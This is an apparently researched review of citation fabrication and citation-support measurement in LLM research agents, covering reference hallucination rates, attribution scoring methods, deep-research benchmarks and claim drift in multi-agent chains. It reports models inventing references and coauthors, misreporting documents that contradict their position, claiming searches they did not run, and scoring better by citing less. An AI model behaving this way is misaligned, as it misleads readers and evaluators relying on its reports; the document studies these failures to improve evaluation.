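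The task was probably harder than ordinary writing. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was itself a published fabrication, so there may have been no real paper that fitted. The prompts also asked for every bibliographic detail. *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026) found that stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid references across four systems. This is consistent with Naboulsi's finding that asking for two citations increased fabrication.

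Fabrication rates for individual models ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model. But Opus 4.8 declined to answer 52.1% of the time. Among the prompts it answered, its fabrication rate was 21.3%, higher than the 13.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost always answered. Opus 4.8 therefore looks better than Sonnet 4.5 only if refusals count as successes, which they probably should for a team that can send refused requests to a searcher.

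### Partly invented references

Those rates cover only references whose titles don't exist. Many of the models' other references named a real paper but got its details wrong. Among references with a real title and a working identifier, the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list in only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the model had typically given the correct first author and invented the coauthors.

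Suppose a real paper is by Okafor, Lindqvist and Rahman, and a model attributes it to Okafor, Chen and Silva (all the names are invented). Someone who searches for the title will find the paper, so the reference is still useful. It also credits two people who had nothing to do with the work. Whether it counts as fabricated depends on the rule, and the choice can change the result enormously. For Claude Sonnet 4.5:

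- 13.0% of responses fail if only a nonexistent title counts.
- 23.4% fail if the response must also include a working identifier.
- 80.1% fail if the journal, year and listed authors must be right as well.

The last two figures include the few prompts that the model declined. Claude Opus 4.6 does about as well as Sonnet 4.5 on the middle rule, where 22.4% fail, but much better on the strictest one, where 45.4% fail.

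Topaz and colleagues apply the strictest rule, but they accept a shortened author list, so "Okafor et al." passes while "Okafor, Chen and Silva" fails. A model can avoid the error by naming fewer people, so part of the difference between two models may come from citation style.

### CiteAudit and its team of checkers

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) labels a reference fake if no such work exists or if its title, authors, venue, year or identifier conflicts with the record. It makes some allowance for name formats and for preprints published later. The references it reports as fake therefore include real papers cited with wrong details.

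Their checker is itself a team of agents. An extractor reads the reference from the PDF, and a memory agent looks for a close match among already verified references. If there is none, a web search agent gathers evidence and a judge compares it with the reference. If the reference fails, a scholar agent fetches records from sources such as Google Scholar for a second decision. This order saves money because most real references never reach the slowest step. However, the memory step could accept a real reference with one false coauthor, because it accepts anything sufficiently similar to a stored reference.

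Shi and colleagues tested the team and several rivals on two sets of references. They made the fakes in the first set by altering real references, for example by swapping a keyword in the title. The second set has 467 faulty references from actual manuscripts and 2,889 correct ones. The table gives the share of fakes each checker caught and the share of real references it wrongly flagged.

| Checker | Caught, altered set | Wrongly flagged, altered set | Caught, real manuscripts | Wrongly flagged, real manuscripts |
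|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's team | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |
| GPTZero, a commercial checker | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |

GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the correct references in the altered set, but nearly half of those from real manuscripts. Shi and colleagues argue that the altered references are a good stand-in for real ones, partly because GPTZero caught the same share of fakes in both sets. That comparison leaves out correct references, of which GPTZero wrongly flagged 17.4% in the altered set and 47.0% in the real manuscripts. A developer who chose a checker using only the altered set could greatly underestimate how often it would flag correct references in real manuscripts.

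CiteAudit's team of agents did much better. Even so, about a quarter of the references it flagged as fake in real manuscripts were correct, because correct references far outnumbered fakes. The share of wrong flags would grow if fakes were rarer.

Shi and colleagues also found that general-purpose models didn't reliably search for a reference when told to. Evaluators therefore need to compare a checking agent's statement that it looked something up with the trace, just as they would a researcher's.

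### Fabricated references in published papers

Studies of published papers, unlike experiments on models, measure the invented references that people let through. Zhao and colleagues searched for the titles of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from PubMed Central, a library of biomedical journal articles. They used the share of unmatched titles before language models came into wide use as the normal error rate, and attributed the later excess to the models. They didn't try to decide which individual references a model had invented.

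By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year. The fabricated references were spread thinly across many papers, and about 85% of those in a sample of bioRxiv preprints remained in the journal version.

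The method assumes that ordinary errors would have stayed at their earlier level. Timing alone can't establish that language models caused the rise, but papers whose wording suggested more use of AI also had more unmatched references. In other respects the count is probably low, because the method checks only titles and so misses real papers cited with invented coauthors. It also accepts a title that several papers have cited, even if nobody can find the work, so it misses ghost references of the kind Tay describes.

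An earlier audit in *The Lancet*, also led by Topaz, found far fewer fabrications. According to Tay's summary, the audit tried to verify 97.1 million references with PubMed identifiers and found 4,046 fabricated ones, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone. The audit identified individual fabricated references, so it could miss many that an estimate based on a statistical excess would include. But it also found an increase, with the share of papers containing at least one fabricated reference rising from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

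### Whether fabricated references are "a thing of the past"

On 28 November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". The study behind it is probably *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), published on 2 November. A Russian news report on that study, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"; Губайловский, 2026), appeared on 24 November.

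In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of its citations were fake. Queen and Zou later retested this and 49 other well-known findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated a citation, though some other models still did.

Queen and Zou class the finding as "expired", which is a weaker claim than the headline's. They count a finding as expired when a trend line fitted across the models falls to a fifth or less of the original effect. If the effect is the share of citations that are fake, originally 55%, the finding could expire while 11% of citations, about one in nine, were still fake.

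The other studies in the table measured different things.

| Study | Who or what wrote the references | What counted as fabricated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen and Zou | 20 models released July 2024 to September 2026, given the 2023 prompts | A cited work that doesn't exist | Rare for GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Topaz and colleagues | 26 models released March 2023 to May 2026, without search | A title in none of four indexes | 10.2% to 98.4% of responses |
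| Rao and colleagues | Ten systems with search, on DRBench | A dead address with no archived copy | 3.0% to 13.3% of addresses |
| Zhao and colleagues | Authors of papers, some of them using AI | Unmatched titles above the earlier level | 0.21% to 1.91% of references in August 2025 |

The task probably explains part of the gap between the first two rows. A model writing a literature review can choose works it remembers well, while a model asked to fill a particular gap can't. The models' ages matter too. As recently as April 2025, at least a third of the references from GPT-4o with web search were not real, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs* (2025).

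So the headline may be right about the strongest recent models on an easy task, but that doesn't mean a team built partly from smaller models is safe. Wherever Topaz and colleagues tested models of different sizes from one developer, the smallest produced the fewest verifiable references. A team that has a small model complete its reference list could publish invented sources, even if its orchestrator almost never produces one when tested alone.

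## Whether the cited source supports the claim

Source 1 in the cycling report is a real page, so a checker can catch the invented yearly rate only by comparing the claim with the page's text. Most studies make this comparison roughly as *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed. The checker takes a source P and a statement s, and asks whether a reader would agree that "According to P, s". A reader would agree that "According to source 1, counted trips rose 12% from 2023 to 2024", but not that "According to source 1, cycling is growing 12% a year". Rashkin and colleagues call a statement that passes this test "attributable to identified sources", or AIS.

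### From a report to a score

Rashkin and colleagues trained people to apply the test by hand. Programs that apply it to thousands of claims usually work in six steps.

1. Split the text into claims. The simplest rule treats each sentence as one claim, as Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, do in their benchmark, ALCE. Other programs have a language model break sentences into smaller statements.
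2. Restore missing context. Nobody can check "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" was and when. Under AIS, the checker judges the full meaning, which in Rashkin and colleagues' example is that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released.
3. Drop claims that need no citation. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) has a language model keep sentences that contain a concrete fact, number, comparison or attribution, and drop introductions, transitions and summaries of claims already cited. Hirsch and colleagues also discard sentences that need no citation before they score an agent.
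4. Pair each remaining claim with its citations.
5. Fetch the sources. ALCE's models cite 100-word passages from a fixed collection, so the text is always at hand. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, have to download live web pages. If a page doesn't load, the checker has learned nothing about whether it supports the claim.
6. Run an entailment test, which decides whether the sources, taken as true, are enough to establish the claim. Gao and colleagues used a model trained specifically for this. Most newer studies use a general language model as the judge, and its mistakes carry through to the final score.

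Two other methods shaped the first two steps. FActScore, from 2023, breaks a text into small facts and reports the percentage supported by a reference such as Wikipedia. SAFE, from 2024, rewrites each fact to stand alone, then searches the web for evidence. Neither uses the answer's own citations, so what they measure is closer to factual accuracy than to citation support. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) reports both FActScore and a separate measure of citation support for the same set of questions.

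Work from 2025 and 2026 applies this outline to long reports that cite the open web, and also looks at claims without a citation. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025) sorts every claim in a report into six types and checks three of them, including claims whose source appears only elsewhere in the report. Sorting is difficult, and the two models tested had F1 scores of about 80 out of 100 at telling checkable claims from the rest. F1 falls both when a filter misses checkable claims and when it lets in other claims.

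The rule for pairing citations with sentences can matter as much as the judge. If a paragraph has three sentences and one citation at the end, the citation may have to support one sentence or all three, depending on the rule. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers, lets a citation cover a set number of claim sentences before it, stopping at the previous citation. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, assign the citation to every uncited sentence before it in the passage. Han and colleagues instead carry citations forward. A model identifies the earlier sentences that an uncited sentence depends on, and the uncited sentence inherits their citations.

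*DeepTRACE*, an audit framework for deep research systems, builds one table showing which sources each statement cites and another showing which sources support it. Comparing the tables can reveal a claim that cites the wrong source but is supported by another in the reference list. A checker that looks only at the attached citation could not distinguish this error from an invented figure.

### How the size of a claim changes the score

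Suppose the cycling report contains this sentence: "Counted trips in the city rose 12% from 2023 to 2024 because of the new protected lanes [1]." Source 1 supports all of it except the cause. If the sentence counts as one claim, its score is 0 out of 1. A finer split gives four claims:

- The city's counted trips rose.
- The rise was 12%.
- It happened between 2023 and 2024.
- The new lanes caused it.

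The score is now 3 out of 4, though the report hasn't changed. The unsupported claim is the one an official deciding whether to build more lanes would care about most, yet adding five trivial claims that source 1 supports, such as "the city counts cycling trips", would raise the score to 8 out of 9.

Two support rates are comparable only if the same method was used to split the text into parts. A sentence counts as supported only when all its parts are, so if every sentence splits into the same number of parts, a finer split can't lower the score. If some sentences split into more parts than others, it can. For example, suppose a text has one supported sentence that makes a single claim and another sentence that makes ten unsupported claims. Its support rate is 1 in 2 when scored by sentence but 1 in 11 when scored by claim.

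Automatic splitters differ in how many claims they extract. Human annotators found 7.2 claims per paragraph in Han and colleagues' test reports. GPT-5.2 extracted 7.9 when it read ten sentences at a time, and GPT-5-mini extracted 5.2 when it read twenty. GPT-5-mini's claims still covered 91% of the annotators' claims, so it mostly merged claims rather than missing them. Han and colleagues chose GPT-5-mini because it costs much less.

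An agent can also get a high citation score by saying very little of its own. Gao and colleagues got almost perfect citation scores by giving the top search result as the whole answer and citing that result. They rely on separate measures of fluency and correctness to catch this.

### Citation recall and precision

Among claims that need a citation, citation recall is the share supported by their cited sources. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Suppose a longer version of the cycling report has ten sentences, each making one claim.

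| Sentences | Need a citation | Citations given | Citations that support the claim | Supported sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 that introduce or sum up | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 2 facts with no citation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 facts with one citation each | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 facts with several citations | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| "Cycling is growing 12% a year [1]" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

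Recall is 5/8, or 62.5%, and precision is 7/9, or about 78%.

An evaluator who looks only at the six sentences with citations would report 5/6, or 83%. That figure is a reasonable measure of how far a reader can trust a citation when there is one, but an agent could raise it by citing less. If the orchestrator deleted the citation from "12% a year" and left the sentence in place, the figure would rise to 5/5 and precision to 7/8, while recall would stay at 5/8. *DEEPRUBRIC* avoids rewarding this by giving a recall score of 0 to any claim that needs a citation and has none.

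The choice makes a large difference for agents that rarely cite. In *DREAM* (2026), Smolagents Open Deep Research, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 4.8 for citation integrity, mainly because it seldom tied its claims to a source. Yet its factuality score of 58.2 was the best of the three open-source systems tested. Much of what it wrote may have been right, but readers had almost no way to check it from its citations.

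Gao and colleagues define the two measures more formally. Let φ(text, sentence) be 1 if the text entails the sentence and 0 if it doesn't. For a sentence *s* with a set of cited passages *C*:

- recall of *s* = 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(all of *C* joined together, *s*) = 1, and otherwise 0.
- precision of a citation *c* = 1 if the recall of *s* is 1 and *c* is not irrelevant, and otherwise 0.
- *c* is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(the rest of *C*, *s*) = 1. In words, *c* can't support the sentence alone, and the other citations support it without *c*.

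Gao and colleagues then average recall over sentences and precision over citations. Under their rule for irrelevance, an agent isn't penalized for citing two sources that each support the same claim. They wanted to allow this because human writers do it too. *Wyvern* (2026), a system that writes reports with text and images, still uses the same formulas.

The formal definition of precision is stricter than the everyday one, because when a sentence is not fully supported, all of its citations score 0, even one that supports most of the sentence. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same outputs under ALCE's definition and a revised one. For one setup of GPT-3.5-turbo, precision was 39.5% under ALCE's definition and 72.3% under the revised one, while recall rose only from 23.7% to 26.1%.

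Some studies use the terms "recall" and "precision" differently. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) defines recall as the share of papers on a fixed reference list that the agent cites, and precision as the share of the agent's cited papers that are on the list. An agent could get perfect scores on both while misreporting every paper it cites.

### "Cited but Not Verified"

Onweller and colleagues tested how often cited pages that load and are relevant also support the claims they are cited for. They gave 14 models a search tool and asked them for cited reports on questions from Du and colleagues' benchmark and from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. A program extracted each sentence with its citations and recorded whether each link worked. For each sentence and cited page, a judge decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts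 in the sentence. Onweller and colleagues call the last result "factual accuracy", but it measures support, since the judge compares the sentence only with the cited page.

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
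| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

More than 94% of links worked for 12 of the 14 models, but the share of claims supported by their cited sources ranged from 24% to 77%. Only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 link checks failed, yet the judge found support for fewer than half of its claims. A reader who clicks a few links and sees relevant pages would trust the claims far too much.

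The scores themselves are less certain than the gap between them. The paper reports 130 questions, but one of its success rates for producing a cited report, 83.3%, isn't possible with that number. All the success rates are possible with 30 questions. If each model was given 30, the three openly available models produced between 5 and 12 cited reports each. The judge also marks a claim as unsupported when it is uncertain, which lowers every model's score.

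#### The fall with more searching

Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make before answering. The table gives the share of pairs in which the page supported the claim.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
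| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Links kept working and pages stayed on topic at least 92% of the time at every depth. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall in support to information overload, arguing that an agent confuses facts more often when it has to combine them from many pages. This is plausible, but the way they measured support could also account for some of the fall.

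The average fall of 42 percentage points that the paper reports could be far from the true figure, because the shallow runs may contain very few citations. The paper doesn't give the counts, but the smallest numbers that fit the percentages at two calls are 14 pairs for GPT-5.4 and five for Claude Opus 4.6. If those are the real counts, the 95% confidence interval for the starting point runs from about 52% to 92% for GPT-5.4 and from about 38% to 96% for Claude.

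Small counts can't easily explain the downward trend, though. Each model's seven results are in descending order except for one neighbouring pair. If depth made no difference, chance would produce an order this close to descending about once in 720 tries. GPT-5.4's fall from 46% to 17% also starts at ten calls, where the figure is based on at least 98 pairs.

A second possibility is that the parser lowers the support scores of long reports. It assigns each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage. Suppose an agent that has searched more writes three sentences of background and a fourth that takes a figure from source 1 and cites it. The parser pairs all four sentences with source 1. The page is relevant to all four but supports only the last, so relevance is 100% and support is 25%. An agent that wrote only the fourth sentence would get 100% for both. Longer paragraphs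 could therefore produce the pattern in the results even if the agent made no more mistakes. The paper doesn't report whether the deeper reports had more sentences per citation.

The program also checks each citation separately. If a sentence combines figures from two pages and cites both, the program may find that neither page alone supports the sentence, and count two failures. Agents that have read more pages probably write more sentences like that.

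A fourth possible explanation is that the judge saw only part of each page. Onweller and colleagues cut each page to its first 5,000 characters for the relevance check, but they don't mention doing so for the support check. If they did, the judge would count a figure on page 30 of a government report as missing, but could still tell the report's topic from its opening. Han and colleagues' checker had an F1 of 91.6 when it saw whole pages and 87.3 when it saw only selected passages. That drop is too small to explain a fall of 20 points or more, but Han and colleagues selected passages for their relevance to the claim, and cutting pages at a fixed length would probably cause a larger drop.

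The results of the main test don't quite fit the overload explanation either. The leading models made between 73 and 211 tool calls in that test. If those counts are per question, GPT-5.4 should have scored at most about 37%, judging by its deep runs, but it scored 47.7%.

Other studies provide mixed evidence for overload. Chaganti varied how much of each source a small model could see while it wrote. Raising the limit from 400 to 1,500 characters per source increased the share of cited claims that were supported from 0.45 to 0.58. But an agent that has to fit 100 pages into its context window may keep only a short extract of each, and Chaganti's model did worse with short extracts. In Han and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5's score for information integrity fell from 6.9 out of 10 with ordinary web search to 6.0 in deep research mode, while Qwen3-235B's rose from 5.1 to 6.4.

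*LegalCiteTrust* (2026) found that search tools can add supporting evidence to Chinese legal reports without automatically making their citations more trustworthy, and gave citation density as one reason. More citations mean more chances to misdescribe a source. That would raise the number of bad citations but not their share, unless the extra citations are also less reliable.

On this evidence, deeper searching probably lowered the measured support for both models, but nobody can yet say how much of the fall came from the agents. A repeat of the experiment could separate the explanations if it scored only sentences that carry their own citation, judged each sentence against all its sources together, and gave the judge whole pages.

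### Other deep research benchmarks

The commercial deep research agents did much better in Du and colleagues' test. For each report, a judge extracts each cited statement and its URL, then merges statements that repeat the same fact from the same page so that an agent can't gain credit by repeating itself. The judge then decides whether the page supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of statements that are supported, and "effective citations" is the average number of supported statements per report.

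Perplexity's deep research agent had a citation accuracy of 90.2% with 31 effective (supported) citations. OpenAI's had 78.0% with 41, and Google's, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had 81.4% with 111. If the accuracy figures hold for a typical report, Google's agent produces about 25 unsupported statements to Perplexity's three or four, but also 80 more supported ones. Google's agent may therefore suit a user who wants many leads to follow up, but probably not one who plans to paste the report into a briefing.

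The difference between 78–90% and 24–77% is unlikely to come mainly from the questions, since Onweller and colleagues drew some of theirs from this benchmark. The two tests also used different models and paired statements with citations differently. In Du and colleagues' test, a language model decides which statement belongs to a citation, so background sentences are less likely to count against the agent. Neither score includes factual claims that have no citation.

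*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, uses a judge to decide which expert-written criteria a report meets. The benchmark has 100 tasks, with an average of 39 criteria per task. About five of these concern citations, and a report meets them by citing the right primary documents. A report could cite a company's annual report, misquote the profit, and still meet these criteria. Scores for citation quality ranged from 42% to 65%.

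Perplexity's own system came first in *DRACO*, which raises doubts, although two features of the design work against that system. The tasks began as questions on which Perplexity's users had been dissatisfied with an earlier answer, and experts revised any task on which the system scored above 90%. The choice of judge is a larger concern for anyone using the scores. The top system scored 70.5% overall with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.4% with GPT-5.2. The leading systems kept their order, but OpenAI's o3 deep research agent beat Claude Opus 4.5 under the Gemini judge and lost to it under the other two.

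| Study | What the score counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Distinct cited statements that the page supports | 78% to 90% for four deep research agents |
| Onweller and colleagues | Pairs of sentence and citation in which the page supports the sentence | 24% to 77% for 14 models |
| Han and colleagues | Several measures of information integrity, including support for some uncited claims | 5.9 to 7.0 out of 10 for five deep research systems |
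| *DRACO* | Expert criteria about citing primary documents | 42% to 65% for seven systems |
| *DREAM* | Citation integrity, which is low if claims go uncited | 4.8 and 1.0 for two open-source agents |

Even the ranking of systems can change from one benchmark to another. Google's agent scored higher than OpenAI's on citation accuracy in Du and colleagues' test, but lower on information integrity in Han and colleagues' test. *DRBench Pro* (2026) warns that comparisons between benchmarks have to account for differences in settings, model versions and how measures are defined. Many of these systems are older than the current leading models, so the results are more useful for comparing methods than for choosing a product.

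### Claims that need more than one source

Suppose one page gives the city's trip count for 2023 and another gives the count for 2024. The orchestrator divides one by the other, writes that counted trips rose 12%, and cites both pages. This is sound research, although neither page states the 12% increase.

Gao and colleagues handle this by joining the cited passages before the entailment test. Removing either page would leave the claim unsupported, so both citations also count towards precision. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training research agents, similarly instructs its judge to consider what the sources cover together. If one source reports that a company launched in 2024 and another that it raised $10 million, together they support a sentence that states both. By contrast, Du and colleagues judge each statement against one web address at a time, which could penalise an agent for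 the synthesis that people want from deep research.

Combining sources can make an unsupported claim look supported. If source 1 reports a rise in one city and source 3 reports a figure of 12% for another, a careless judge could treat them together as support for a claim that neither source makes.

The judge may also have to do arithmetic or supply background knowledge. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the judge has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. People will disagree about how much such knowledge the test should allow.

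### Partial support

Source 1 supports part of "cycling is growing 12% a year", since it reports a rise of 12%. A judge limited to yes or no has to count partial support as one or the other, and studies differ on which. *Dr.Credit* gives full marks only if the sources support every important qualifier. *DEEPRUBRIC*, when it scores precision, accepts a citation if the source supports some key points of the statement, so source 1 would probably pass.

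How partial support is counted can change the support rate a lot. Suppose a judge finds full support for five claims out of ten, partial support for three and none for two. The support rate is 50% if partial support counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for checking references in scientific manuscripts, reports results under both a strict and a lenient rule, so readers can at least see the difference.

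A separate category for partial support helps only if the people using the score take it seriously. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) classes a claim as partially supported if it has some basis in the cited paper but generalises too far or overstates the strength of the finding, and grades this as a minor error. The orchestrator's yearly rate would fall into that category, but the error isn't minor for an official who plans cycle lanes around it. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) instead sorts distorted citations into nine types of error, which tells a developer more about what to fix.

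Models overstate in this way even when they are given the right papers. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gave six systems the relevant papers and asked whether earlier work had already studied various research questions. Independent checks rejected 26 of the 38 claims that a supplied paper closely matched the question (68%, with an uncertainty range of 38% to 100%). When the systems checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones but also 3 of the 12 correct ones.

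### Snippets without their context

A snippet can appear to support a claim that the full page contradicts. For example, the line "trips rose 12%" looks like good evidence for the cycling report, but the sentence before it shows that the figure is for a neighbouring city. Checking a citation therefore requires the context of the source as well as the context of the claim.

Agents that write from extracts face the same problem. Gao and colleagues gave ChatGPT either five full passages or ten shortened ones and had it answer questions with citations.

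| What the model saw | Correct answers covered | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five full passages | 40.4% | 73.6% | 72.5% |
| Ten summaries | 43.3% | 68.9% | 61.8% |
| Ten snippets | 41.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| Ten summaries, with the option to open the full text | 39.1% | 73.4% | 66.5% |

With summaries, the model covered more of the correct answers but cited them less well. Letting it open the full text restored citation recall but not precision, and the gain in correct answers disappeared. The comparison changes both the number of passages and their length, so it can't isolate the harm done by shortening. Chaganti held the sources fixed and found that most of the benefit of longer extracts came between 400 and 800 characters per source. For a team whose searcher passes on one or two lines per page, slightly longer extracts may be an easy improvement.

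### Sources that are wrong

If a report copies a misprint from the city's page, such as 12% for 1.2%, the page still fully supports it. Rashkin and colleagues accept this deliberately. They assume that the source is reliable and leave its quality to other measures.

A well-informed agent creates the opposite problem when it makes an accurate claim that the cited source doesn't support. Suppose the researcher recognises the misprint and writes "counted trips rose 1.2% [1]". The note is correct, but an official who opens the cited page will find a figure ten times larger, with no explanation for the difference.

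Models sometimes misreport a source that conflicts with their own position. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested how often models report what a document states. Claude Sonnet did so for 66.7% of documents that conflicted with its position and about 99% of those that agreed with it. When the prompt had the model reason step by step first, the figures fell to 10.3% for conflicting documents and 42.4% for agreeing ones, often because it treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment. It treated surprising but correct claims the same way, so a developer can't assume that departing from the source makes a report more accurate.

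The researcher could instead write, "The city's page gives 12% [1], but its own table implies 1.2%." Source 1 supports both halves of that sentence if the table is on the same page. This wording reports the conflict to the orchestrator, which can then have it checked.

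## How claims change as they pass from agent to agent

Even if the researcher copies source 1 correctly, a later agent can change the claim. An evaluator can track the claim by comparing its wording after each hand-over with the original, using the same entailment test as a citation check but applying it in both directions.

### Five kinds of change

*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) tests whether each new message entails the original claim and whether the claim entails the message. These two tests and a separate test for contradiction give five classes. In the examples below, the original claim is "Counted trips in the city rose 12% from 2023 to 2024."

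| Class | Message entails original | Original entails message | Example of a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Yes | Yes | "From 2023 to 2024, the city's counted trips went up by 12%." |
| Expanded | Yes | No | "Counted trips in the city rose 12% from 2023 to 2024 because of the new lanes." |
| Reduced | No | Yes | "Counted trips in the city rose from 2023 to 2024." |
| Contradicted | – | – | "Counted trips in the city fell 12% from 2023 to 2024." |
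| Lost | No | No | "The city has several bicycle repair shops." |

A small model trained for entailment supplies the probabilities. The program first checks for contradiction and assigns that class if its probability is at least 0.65. Otherwise, it leniently counts entailment in either direction as a "yes" if its probability is at least 0.30. Cao and Dou chose these thresholds because they gave the most accurate results on 145 messages that a language model had labelled and a person had corrected.

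The orchestrator's sentence, "cycling is growing 12% a year", and the original claim don't entail each other. Applying the rules strictly puts the orchestrator's sentence in the "lost" class, along with the sentence about repair shops. The classes therefore record whether a claim survived, but not how misleading the new version is.

Each message is also compared with the original claim, not with the message before it. If the third agent loses a claim, the fourth agent's message will probably count as lost too, even if the fourth agent copied the third's message faithfully. The class alone therefore doesn't show which agent made the error.

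### Unsupported detail accretion

The classes don't measure how much an agent adds. For that, Cao and Dou define unsupported detail accretion as the share of factual units in a message that neither the original claim nor the available evidence supports:

accretion = unsupported factual units in the message / all factual units in the message

A program splits the message into units at sentence breaks, semicolons and line breaks, and between joined clauses. A unit counts as supported if the original claim or the evidence entails it with a probability of at least 0.50. Accretion is the share of units that are unsupported. For example, "Counted trips in the city rose 12% from 2023 to 2024, and the new lanes caused the rise" has two units, and the second is unsupported, so accretion is 0.5. If the next agent adds "The mayor plans to build more lanes", which is also unsupported, accretion rises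 to 2/3.

The original claim counts as support even when it is itself unsupported. An agent that passes on a baseless claim word for word therefore gets an accretion of 0, the best possible score. An agent that adds "nobody has verified this" could score worse, because the original claim doesn't entail the warning. So the measure can show whether agents embellish an unsupported claim, but not whether they notice that it is unsupported.

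### Growth in chains of small models

Cao and Dou took their claims from FEVER, a collection of statements that people had checked against Wikipedia. They used only claims labelled "not enough info", which the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Each claim passed through five agents. Every agent saw only the previous agent's text and had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next one, with no evidence to check the text against.

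Five of the chains each used a different model throughout, and a sixth used all five models in a fixed order. The models were all small and openly available, with four to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each claim went through every chain three times, and the reported percentages are consistent with a set of 500 claims. The figures below for one-model chains are averages over the five models.

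| Stage | Kept, one model | Accretion, one model | Model in the mixed chain | Kept, mixed chain | Accretion, mixed chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.7% | 0.207 | Qwen3 8B | 93.5% | 0.060 |
| 2 | 68.9% | 0.258 | Gemma 3 4B | 90.3% | 0.071 |
| 3 | 65.8% | 0.285 | Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.148 |
| 4 | 64.0% | 0.301 | Mistral 7B | 41.6% | 0.466 |
| 5 | 62.7% | 0.311 | Granite 3.3 8B | 31.3% | 0.590 |

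In the one-model chains, the first agent added two thirds of the final accretion, and each later agent added less than the one before. Shortening a chain from five agents to three would have made little difference.

The mixed chain looks much worse, but more than half of its accretion appeared at one step, Mistral's. Because the models always ran in the same order, the cause could be Mistral itself, its place in the chain or the altered text it received. The mixed chain also started unusually well because Qwen was first. If Qwen also scored about 0.060 at the first stage of its own chain, the other four models must have averaged about 0.24 at the first stage of theirs.

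A separate experiment makes Mistral the more likely cause. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. Mistral 7B lost facts faster than Llama 3.1 8B in all 18 combinations of language and document type. When the two models shared the work through Thai, the text lost less than with Mistral alone but more than with Llama alone. Through French, the two together did slightly worse than either model alone. Mixing models may therefore do some harm, but having a weak model in the chain seems to matter more.

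Accretion involves more than added details. By the last stage of the mixed chain, 28.9% of messages had expanded the claim, 20.7% contradicted it and 12.3% had lost it. If the accretion score of 0.590 is an average over messages, the expanded ones can account for at most 0.289 of it, and the rest must come mainly from messages that altered or replaced the claim.

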